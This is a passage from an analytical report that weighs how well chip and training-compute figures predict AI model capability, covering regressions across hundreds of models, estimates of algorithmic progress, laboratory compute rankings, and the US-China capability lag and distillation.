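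There are too few observations to settle how well these figures forecast capability. Chip data that begin in 2022 allow at most four separate one-year tests by mid-2026. The 13 record reasoning models don't provide 13 independent tests, because 10 came from OpenAI and some are versions of the same model. The 2024 acceleration is also only one observation.

If the compute forecast and the naive baseline differ by 3 points every year, as in the first row of the table, measurement error alone means it would take about six separate years to tell them apart, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the difference (own arithmetic). It would take longer if compute growth settled at a constant rate, because the two forecasts would stop differing.

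Epoch AI has published a naive forecast that will soon be testable. Using data from 1 September 2026, it projects that a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027 would score about 170 on Epoch AI's index, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. Epoch AI has since rebuilt the index, so a fair test requires either using the old method or converting scores between editions.

### Did the laboratories' compute speed up?

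The world's stock of compute may be the wrong series to use, because the leading laboratories' share of it can change. If their compute had accelerated in 2024 while the world's slowed, there could still be a constant link between capability and the laboratories' own compute.

OpenAI's figures don't support this. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold in 2024. In 2025 it grew 4.5-fold according to the estimate based on power, or 3.2-fold according to its cloud bill. OpenAI held the ECI record at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the record's yearly gains of 16.5 and 12.4 points are also the gains of its own models. Its capability therefore grew more slowly in the second year, while its compute grew faster on the power-based estimate and more slowly on the cloud bill (own arithmetic). Two years are too few to choose between these results.

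The time horizon makes the mismatch clearer. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months, but its later estimate for the period since 2024 was close to three. In the proportional-growth model described earlier, compute's logarithmic growth rate has to rise by the same factor as the time horizon's. If fourfold yearly growth in compute supported a seven-month doubling time, a four-month doubling time requires 11-fold growth and a three-month one 25-fold (own arithmetic). OpenAI's compute grew far more slowly than either rate.

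The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the time horizon sped up by only 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. A single model can change the estimate a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of 19 minutes in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes in November 2025, which implies a doubling time of 4.3 months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, and those ends imply doubling times of 6.7 and 2.8 months respectively (own arithmetic).

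A five-month doubling time would still require compute to grow roughly sevenfold a year. Only the 6.7-month doubling time, which requires about 4.3-fold growth, fits the range of estimates for OpenAI (own arithmetic). The size of training runs doesn't appear to have accelerated enough either. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This average could hide an acceleration, but Epoch's rough estimates for individual models don't suggest one at OpenAI. By those estimates, GPT-5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier.

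More likely, the laboratories changed how they used their chips. Epoch AI lists several changes within a few months of each other: more reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more compute used for each answer. All of these need chips, but a count of the world's chips doesn't show what they are used for, so the shift didn't show up in it. A forecaster would have needed data on how laboratories divided their compute, and outsiders had almost none in 2024.

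### Looking for outside shocks

Compute figures could forecast capability well even if compute were not the cause. A close relation between changes in compute and capability would not show which drives the other, because capability also drives compute, as in the rush for H100s that followed ChatGPT. Investors' enthusiasm could also drive both.

To separate these explanations, researchers need an event that changed how much compute a laboratory had for reasons unrelated to its models. Export controls on chips are an imperfect example because governments impose them partly in response to progress in AI. They also push developers to use their remaining chips more efficiently, which affects capability separately from the loss of compute.

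The delay to Nvidia's GB200 in early 2025, caused by overheating racks, is a better candidate because the fault was unrelated to the quality of anyone's models. Google trains its models on its own TPUs, so the delay should have hurt it less than laboratories that depended on Nvidia. Google did take the ECI record from OpenAI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025, but OpenAI regained it with o3 on 16 April.

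That sequence is consistent with the theory but doesn't test it. Nobody has published how much compute each laboratory lost to the delay, and the effect may have been too small to detect. Based on the links calculated above, a laboratory with 30% less compute than planned would lose 2 to 4.5 ECI points (own arithmetic), which is less than the width of the 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone (almost five points).

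## How much of the difference between models does training compute explain?

Forecasters have only a few yearly observations of chip totals, but hundreds of models have known or estimated training compute, so researchers can compare the models directly. Training compute explains about a third of the differences in test scores across models of all kinds, and more than 90% among models built with the same recipe in different sizes. Estimates of how much it contributed to the frontier's gains over several years range from less than half to all of the gains.

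### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, corrected it for lucky guesses, and fitted this equation:

$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \text{constant} + \beta\log_{10}(\text{compute}) + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{remainder}$$

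The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which has no upper or lower limit, unlike the score itself. The period term takes one value in each of three periods and captures improvements that the whole field shares. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is whatever makes a model better or worse than the other terms predict.

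The estimate of *β* is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies a model's odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, and a tenfold increase in compute would raise its score to 69%. Another tenfold increase would raise it to 83% (own arithmetic).

According to the period terms, models released from July 2024 onwards needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score than those released before October 2023. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the shared improvement in efficiency was about 3.5-fold a year (own arithmetic). Individual models vary more than that. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency need 41 times less compute for a given score than those at the 10th percentile. At equal compute, that gap is equivalent to scoring 65% rather than 35% (own arithmetic).

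To divide up the variance, Mertens and colleagues added the factors in every possible order and averaged how much each one improved the fit. The middle row of the table is our own arithmetic.

| Share of the variation in scores | All 809 models | 122 models from ten major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% | 45% |
| Period and developer together | 21% | 19% |
| Unexplained | 47% | 36% |

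All ten major developers appear to get more out of compute than small developers do, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain for the leading laboratories. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are all around tenfold, with error ranges that include no advantage (own arithmetic). The estimate for Microsoft is 60-fold and much more certain, but part of that advantage probably comes from an OpenAI model. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft's phi-4 learned from text written by OpenAI's stronger GPT-4o, and the regression excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o.

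### How compute can explain both 32% and 88%

Mertens and colleagues also say that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They calculate this figure for a single top model by adding up what each term contributes to its log-odds and dividing the compute term by the total, so it is not a share of variance. Compute's share is 77% for Llama 2 70B, the Meta model that led in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which led in the last.

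These percentages depend on the starting level of compute, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the starting level is about 10^18 FLOP. Starting from 10^21 FLOP gives 62% and 84% (own arithmetic).

Comparing the two models directly avoids this problem. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 30.2%, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, which is more than the whole difference. Shared progress contributed +0.7, the developer +0.3, and the remainder −1.3. The negative remainder means that GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than other OpenAI models, and Llama 2 70B did better than other Meta models.

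This is consistent with the 32% figure. The two frontier models differ almost 5,000-fold in compute, which outweighs a 41-fold difference in efficiency. Two rival models released in the same month may differ only two- or threefold in compute, so efficiency can easily decide which one is better.

I'm less convinced that a slope of 0.79 applies at the frontier. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger models of major developers, the slope fell to 0.47, which means ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to only 61%. With that slope, compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. By my arithmetic, the period terms for the same group imply that shared progress cut the compute needed about 50-fold, compared with 7.5-fold in the full sample. These estimates are based on only 61 models, and the compute figures for many of the largest are uncertain,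 which could make the slope look flatter than it is.

### Guessed compute and other weaknesses

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models, most importantly the large closed ones, and they acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

That compute estimate looks too high. OpenAI had an estimated 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024, two months before it released the model. At 40% utilisation, the entire fleet would have needed about five months to do that much computation with 8-bit numbers, or ten months with 16-bit numbers (own arithmetic). The fleet was smaller for most of 2024, and OpenAI also had experiments to run and users to serve. If the true figure was a tenth as large, compute's contribution to the gain since Llama 2 70B falls from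 2.9 to 2.1, using the same slope, which is still most of the gain (own arithmetic).

Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the models that relied on guessed figures. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model that scored 73.2%, and compute contributed +1.5 to its lead over Llama 2 70B. The published breakdown contains an error. Its parts add up to 1.2, its stated total is 2.5, and the two scores imply 1.8 (own arithmetic). Compute is the largest contributor whichever total is used, but its exact share is unclear.

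The benchmark also makes the estimates less reliable, because small changes in score near the top of the scale become large changes in log-odds. A rise from 84.6% to 90% counts as much as one from 50% to 62% (own arithmetic), so a few flawed questions could noticeably distort the result for a top model. How much compute matters also depends partly on the test. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, compute's share of frontier performance was lower, at 73% to 75%, shared progress was faster, at 11-fold, and the spread in efficiency within developers was 186-fold.

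All these results also describe how well the equation fits the models used to estimate it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to a forecast by fitting earlier models and checking the fit on later ones. It adds about 2,400 open-weight models, most of them released between April 2024 and March 2026. It estimates a ceiling rather than an average. The ceiling is the score that developers can reach by further training a base model with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, the ceiling stayed fairly stable over time.

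The highest score that models can reach with a given amount of training compute can be stable even when many models score well below it. A stable ceiling therefore supports using compute to estimate the most an actor could achieve, but not to predict a particular model's score. However, most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, and a closed laboratory may have methods that raise the ceiling.

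### Models built by the same recipe

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. A family is a set of models that a developer trains by one recipe at several sizes. The researchers reduced the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks to a few underlying measures, the first of which accounted for nearly 80% of the variation.

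Within each model family with known training compute, this measure rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A straight line explained more than 90% of the variation in every family (R-squared above 0.9). This close fit is limited evidence, because most families have only three to five models, and a line fits almost any three rising points well. Ten times more compute raised the measure by 0.52 for Llama 2 but only 0.13 for OPT, an older family from Meta. A better recipe can therefore change how much a developer gains from the next tenfold increase in compute, which a fixed efficiency multiplier can't represent.

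Whitfill and colleagues ran a similar test to check their forecasting model's assumption that the time horizon rises by a constant percentage for each 1% of extra compute. They used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also measured the time horizon directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

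This gave 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but used the same slope for all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the combinations.

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text. The biggest model may have had too little text for its size and so wasted some of its compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

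The researchers don't call the result decisive, because it comes from only two model families and the curve may flatten at the top. A curve that flattens fits slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972. The 30 points also come from far fewer than 30 separately trained models, so they provide less independent evidence than 30 such models would.

These results differ from the 32% for all models because the models compared here share the same data and methods, so little besides compute varies. A laboratory planning a larger version of its own model is in roughly this position and can predict the result fairly well. Someone forecasting from chip counts has to predict the capability of models that will use data and methods that don't exist yet.

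### Is algorithmic progress threefold or sixtyfold a year?

Forecasting from compute also requires knowing how quickly training methods improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects estimates of this algorithmic progress. The best-known comes from a 2024 study, which Ho summarises in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The highest is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk.

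| Source | Yearly fall in the compute needed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho | 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | Compute to reach a given time horizon |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Compute to reach a given score on the index behind the ECI, at the frontier |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold (2 to 50) | A best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning |
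| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Least compute used to match a given score, 2023–2025 |

MIRI's estimate measures catch-up, meaning how little compute a later developer needs to match a score that someone has already reached. Later developers can train their models on the outputs of the stronger model, a technique called distillation. In an early case, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the larger model it learned from, using 3% of the training compute. A laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so the catch-up rate is a poor guide to how fast the frontier moves.

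The estimate is also unstable. MIRI calculated a separate rate for each level of capability. The headline figures are the median of those rates, 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of them, about 60-fold. At one level the rate was 30,000-fold, which Epoch AI treats as an obvious outlier.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to isolate progress at the frontier and leaves out models known to be distilled. It first estimates how much capability compute buys within a family, the slope *k*, and then assigns the rest of the improvement to algorithms. If *Δb* is the yearly gain in capability that compute doesn't explain, then:

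$$\text{yearly fall in compute needed} = e^{\Delta b/k}$$

Because *k* is in the exponent, small changes in it greatly change the result. The Llama 2 family's slope of 0.20 gives a fourfold yearly fall, while the Llama 3.1 family's slope of 0.12 gives a 20-fold yearly fall. The paper finds no clear reason for the difference between the families.

With the average slope, algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, while the frontier gained 0.55, which leaves a little under half of the gain for compute. The paper's range for algorithms, 0.1 to 0.5 units, would leave 10% to 80% for compute (own arithmetic). Mertens and colleagues estimated that compute contributed more than the whole gain, but they studied different models on a single benchmark, and their result relies heavily on a guess at GPT-4.5's compute.

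Even the threefold estimate could be too high. Studies of existing models can't easily separate better algorithms from the larger datasets that arrived in the same years. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) compares such estimates with controlled experiments, in which researchers change the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed. Extra data helped much more in the experiments than in the observational estimates. On a first estimate, the observational method overstates the rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of nine. Because that rate is measured on a logarithmic scale, dividing it by nine would reduce a threefold yearly gain to about 1.13-fold (own arithmetic).

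Other experiments suggest that much of the progress would not have happened without larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time and measured the loss. At small scale, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and others in the literature explained less than a further tenfold gain.

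Much of the rest depended on scale. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. This supports the earlier concern that algorithmic progress may not be separable from growth in compute. But Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. The experiments also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the gain.

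Over two years, algorithmic progress of threefold a year multiplies effective compute by 9, and progress of 60-fold a year multiplies it by 3,600. Growth in training compute, at fivefold a year, contributes a factor of 25 (own arithmetic). Applying the 60-fold catch-up rate to the frontier therefore causes a much larger forecasting error than any plausible miscount of chips.

### Compute that training totals miss

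Mertens and colleagues left out 10 reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data don't include the compute a model uses while it reasons. When they added these models as a check, training compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but it explained a smaller share of the difference between models. Reasoning models have since set the records, so leaving them out matters more now than it did in early 2025.

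Total training compute can be a very misleading guide to a model's capability, as OpenAI's o1 shows. A 2025 article by Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind compares o1 with GPT-4o, which was probably its base model. Reinforcement learning likely added less than 10% to the training compute, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on MATH Level 5 rose from 50% to 95%.

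Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 12 more percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5. At those rates, matching o1's gains through ordinary training would take 260 times the compute on GPQA Diamond and 440 times on MATH Level 5 (own arithmetic). These figures are probably too high, because Denain's trends mix old and new training recipes and the mathematics trend is noisy. Epoch AI also lists another estimate, which puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at about tenfold on such tests. Even a tenfold gain is far more than a 10% increase in total training compute would suggest.

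Part of o1's improvement came from reasoning for longer when it answers. Nobody can separate this part cleanly from the effect of training, because reinforcement learning taught the model to use the extra time well.

The first reasoning models improved a lot with little extra compute, partly because reinforcement learning started from a small base. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months. Starting from 10% of pretraining compute, one more tenfold increase makes the two equal (own arithmetic). After that, reinforcement learning can't keep growing at that pace without a much larger total compute budget, so the returns of the o1 period are a poor guide to later models.

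Training totals also omit compute that a laboratory uses on other models. If a small model is trained on a large one's outputs, the usual count includes only the small one's training. It also leaves out compute used for reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning, and often for generating synthetic data. Generating the synthetic text for phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the model's pretraining, though Epoch AI calls this an extreme case.

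A count of a laboratory's chips includes the chips that do this work, so in principle it could track capability better than any one model's training compute. But the regressions in this section all use training compute, so their slopes can't simply be applied to a chip count.

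## Does the laboratory or country with more chips have the better models?

At the end of 2025, among five leading laboratories, those with more chips tended to have better models, though five is too few to rule out chance. The United States has roughly ten times as much AI compute as China, but its best models are only about seven months ahead.

### The five laboratories

The table compares each laboratory's estimated compute with the quality of its best model at two dates.

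| Laboratory | Compute, December 2025 (H100e) | Best ECI score by the end of 2025 | Place among the five, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 152.0 (GPT-5.2) | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 154.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 3rd to 5th |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 149.9 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 1st |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | lowest of the five (Llama 4) | 3rd to 5th |
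| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 147.4 (Grok 4) | 3rd to 5th |

The ECI scores come from an Epoch AI edition that ends in December 2025. Meta's best public models then were still the Llama 4 family from April, which were far behind the others.

The rank correlation between compute and the 2025 scores is 0.8 (own arithmetic), where 1 means the two orders match and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Of the 120 possible orderings of five laboratories, 16 give a correlation at least that far from zero, so chance alone would produce one this strong 13% of the time (a two-sided p of 0.13). The order at the top is also uncertain, because the intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 overlap. A later edition of the index ranks OpenAI first at the end of 2025. If Google came second, the correlation would be 0.9.

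Chips need time to affect models, so the July column is the fairer test. It uses the Artificial Analysis index instead of the ECI. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked highest that month. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came third, ahead of every model from the other three laboratories. The rank correlation between laboratories' December compute and their July standing is between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on how those three laboratories are ordered (own arithmetic).

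Anthropic is the clearest exception, with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute and, by June 2026, the highest ECI score of any laboratory. It looks like less of an exception if only research compute is counted. Anthropic spent about 60% of its compute budget on research in 2025, and OpenAI spent about half. Applying those shares to their fleets gives 0.71 million H100e for Anthropic and 0.87 million for OpenAI (own arithmetic), a difference well within the error of the estimates.

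Meta had more compute than SpaceXAI and weaker models. An error in the compute estimate may partly explain this, since Meta's interval starts at 606,000 H100e, about the same as SpaceXAI's fleet. Meta also used only a small part of its chips for its largest disclosed training run, and it never released the resulting model. Its new laboratory was only months old at the end of 2025. By late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Meta was ahead of every Chinese developer on the Artificial Analysis index. Its chips may have made this recovery possible after a bad year.

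The number of chips a developer has can be a poor guide to the size of its training runs. SpaceXAI had the fewest chips of the five, but Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Grok 4 still scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5.

### Do good models buy chips?

Some of the correlation between compute and model quality may come from good models earning the money that pays for chips. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, and its spending on compute nearly quadrupled. Investors also give more money to laboratories whose models are doing well.

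Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's Colossus 1 in May 2026 is the most direct example of chips moving from a laboratory with weaker models to one with better models. If nothing else had changed since December, the deal would have raised Anthropic's compute to about 1.47 million H100e and cut SpaceXAI's to 0.34 million (own arithmetic). Compute figures from after the deal would therefore match capability more closely, even if the extra chips had not yet improved any model.

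Google and Meta are better cases for isolating the effect of chips, because advertising pays for most of their chips. Google's record is mixed. It had one of the two best models at the end of 2025, but seven months later it was behind Kimi K3 on a different index. Meta's record for 2025 is poor. Neither record suggests that a large fleet of chips paid for by another business reliably produces the best model, but two companies are too few to settle the question.

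Growth rates seem to fit compute better. On scaling01's trend lines, Anthropic's ECI score rises 18.1 points a year and OpenAI's 14.3, a ratio of 1.27. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and the ratio of the logarithms of those rates is 1.26 (own arithmetic). The close match is mostly luck. Including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, raises its rate to 25 points a year and the ratio to 1.75. Revenue could also be driving the spending on compute.

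### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the compute gap between the United States and China differ because they compare different things. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate, in which 72% of AI compute went to the United States and about 10% to China, implies a sevenfold gap. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the gap in accessible compute at about tenfold. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at 16-fold.

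The usual measure of China's lag in capability is how long ago the American frontier reached the best Chinese model's current score. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, scored 145.1 on the ECI in November 2025. The first American model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, released just under seven months earlier. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

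Kimi K3 seemed to end that pattern in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one ranking, three months after the US government's testing centre had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. But the size of Kimi K3's lag depends heavily on the test:

- It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01.
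- On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months from preliminary results.
- A joint assessment by the American and British governments, cited in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 does well. The ECI also covers research-level mathematics, where Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The longer lags are therefore the better guide to general capability.

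Later evidence suggests that seven months is still a reasonable estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. By late 2026, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

All of these figures are based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap, because American laboratories often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly.

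The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Before April 2024, the best ECI score rose about 8 points a year, so seven months of progress equalled 5 points. At the later rate of about 15 points a year, seven months equals 9 points. The actual gap at the end of 2025 was 8.7 points (own arithmetic).

### How many months is a tenfold gap worth?

Suppose two countries have equally good methods and put the same share of their compute into their largest runs. The one with less compute will then reach a given level of effective compute later, by

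$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\log(\text{compute ratio})}{\log(\text{yearly growth of effective compute})}$$

The table applies this to the three estimates of the compute gap (own arithmetic).

| Yearly growth of effective compute | 7-fold gap | 10-fold gap | 16-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10.1 months | 12.0 months | 14.4 months |
| 13-fold | 9.1 months | 10.8 months | 13.0 months |
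| 15-fold (training compute 5-fold, algorithms 3-fold) | 8.6 months | 10.2 months | 12.3 months |
| 50-fold (training compute 5-fold, algorithms 10-fold) | 6.0 months | 7.1 months | 8.5 months |

Effective compute grows so fast that a tenfold advantage in chips amounts to a lead of only about a year, even if the country behind copies nothing.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and methods. With a 16-fold gap in compute, a 13-month lag implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. That is plausible, since fivefold annual growth in training compute and threefold annual algorithmic progress would together give 15-fold growth. But Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, which would reduce the expected lag to 8.5 months. Copying would then have shortened the lag by only a month or two,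 to the observed seven months, instead of by about half. If the compute gap were sevenfold, the expected lag would be about six months, and copying wouldn't be needed to explain why China is only seven months behind.

IFP's own figures are harder to reconcile. It reports a US lead of about eight months and says that stopping distillation could add about seven more. If a tenfold gap in compute explained all 15 months, effective compute would be growing only 6.3-fold a year (own arithmetic), but IFP says training efficiency alone may be improving at least tenfold a year. Either the United States has large advantages besides compute, or the seven-month figure for distillation, which IFP attributes to an American industry estimate, is too high.

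### Why a few chips can go a long way

A country's total compute is a poor guide to how good its best model is, partly because a single training run needs few of the country's chips. Epoch AI roughly estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, about 11,000 H100 equivalents could do that in 90 days with 8-bit numbers, or about 21,000 with 16-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's *Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts China's compute at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, so the run would need less than 1% of it. Training Grok 4 would need 3% to 6% (own arithmetic).

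The largest Chinese training runs use less compute than the largest American ones, but the difference is not always as large as the gap in chips. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used an estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of the estimate for GPT-5. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that gap corresponds to 6.6 months (own arithmetic), so it could account for most of the observed lag without any distillation. Both estimates are speculative, and the gap would be 33-fold if the comparison were with Grok 4.

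Chinese companies can concentrate their chips only so far, because several of them compete for a small supply. ChinaTalk argues that they would have to pool their chips more tightly than any American laboratory does. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than an individual training run. A shortage limits how many users a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, and benchmarks don't measure either.

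Developers with fewer chips can also copy the leaders' methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. Followers who know that a method works can skip the failed experiments that led to it. They can also build on models whose weights are public, and ChinaTalk points out that they can buy training environments and datasets for less a few months after the leaders did.

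### What does distillation add?

Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so a follower can gain the results of reinforcement learning while avoiding much of the computation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In one experiment, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

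Chinese laboratories seem to do this on a large scale. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a report by Anthropic that three Chinese firms had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five firms in five months. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they don't measure how much the resulting models improved.

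Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation helps most where a laboratory has no full training process of its own for a skill. Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories publish genuine innovations. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder banned his laboratory from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make Claude hard to overtake.

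Distillation means that some of the compute behind a Chinese model is in American data centres and counted in American companies' inventories. Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1 (own arithmetic from Epoch AI's estimates), but the two scored about the same on the ECI. A forecast based on chip inventories would have predicted a much larger gap. Better methods could explain the result as easily as distillation, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two apart.

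### Will the lead shrink or grow?

Some observers think that chip counts exaggerate the American lead. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the performance gap fell to 6%, from an earlier average of 10% to 15%. But a percentage gap in scores can shrink because the leading models already answer most of the questions correctly, so it doesn't convert into months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that China already has enough compute for frontier AI because it can connect many weaker chips. Nvidia would profit from fewer restrictions on sales to China, and Moonshot, which develops Kimi, gains customers if they believe that Kimi matches Claude.

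The opposing argument is that compute advantages compound. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that AI systems will increasingly do this research themselves. It says tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Revenue matters too, and 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

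Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict. Saif Khan, who estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, helped design the American export controls and now runs a think tank affiliated with IFP, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. His estimate and IFP's shouldn't count as independent. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu also thinks the gap may be widening, because American companies keep their strongest models private. He has less reason to flatter American laboratories, although a Chinese executive who needs chips may benefit from stressing how far behind his country is.

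The record so far favours neither side. Recent estimates put the lag at six to seven months, close to the average since 2023, but it has varied between four and 14 months over that time. The formula predicts a constant lag if the compute ratio and the growth rate of effective compute both stay the same. If only the ratio changed, it would have to be squared, from tenfold to a hundredfold, for the lag to double.

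Two changes in late 2026 may provide a better test. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data lost to distillation by 90% to 99%. On 16 November, the US government issued a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. Existing providers have 90 days to get one. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models.

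If China's chip stock grows 2.6-fold a year, losing that third would set the stock back about five months. It would set capability back only one to two months, because algorithms also improve (own arithmetic). If distillation is worth six or seven months, ending it should have a much larger effect, and the lag should eventually exceed a year. If the defences hold and the government enforces the rule, but the lag rises to only eight or nine months, that would suggest distillation mattered less than its critics claim.

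## How have past compute-based forecasts turned out?

Forecasters have predicted the world's supply of compute fairly well a year ahead. They have done worse at predicting how much of it would go into one model and what that model could do. Few of their capability forecasts have reached their target dates, and of the two best-known ones, one seems to have overestimated progress and the other underestimated it.

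### OpenAI's 2018 trend

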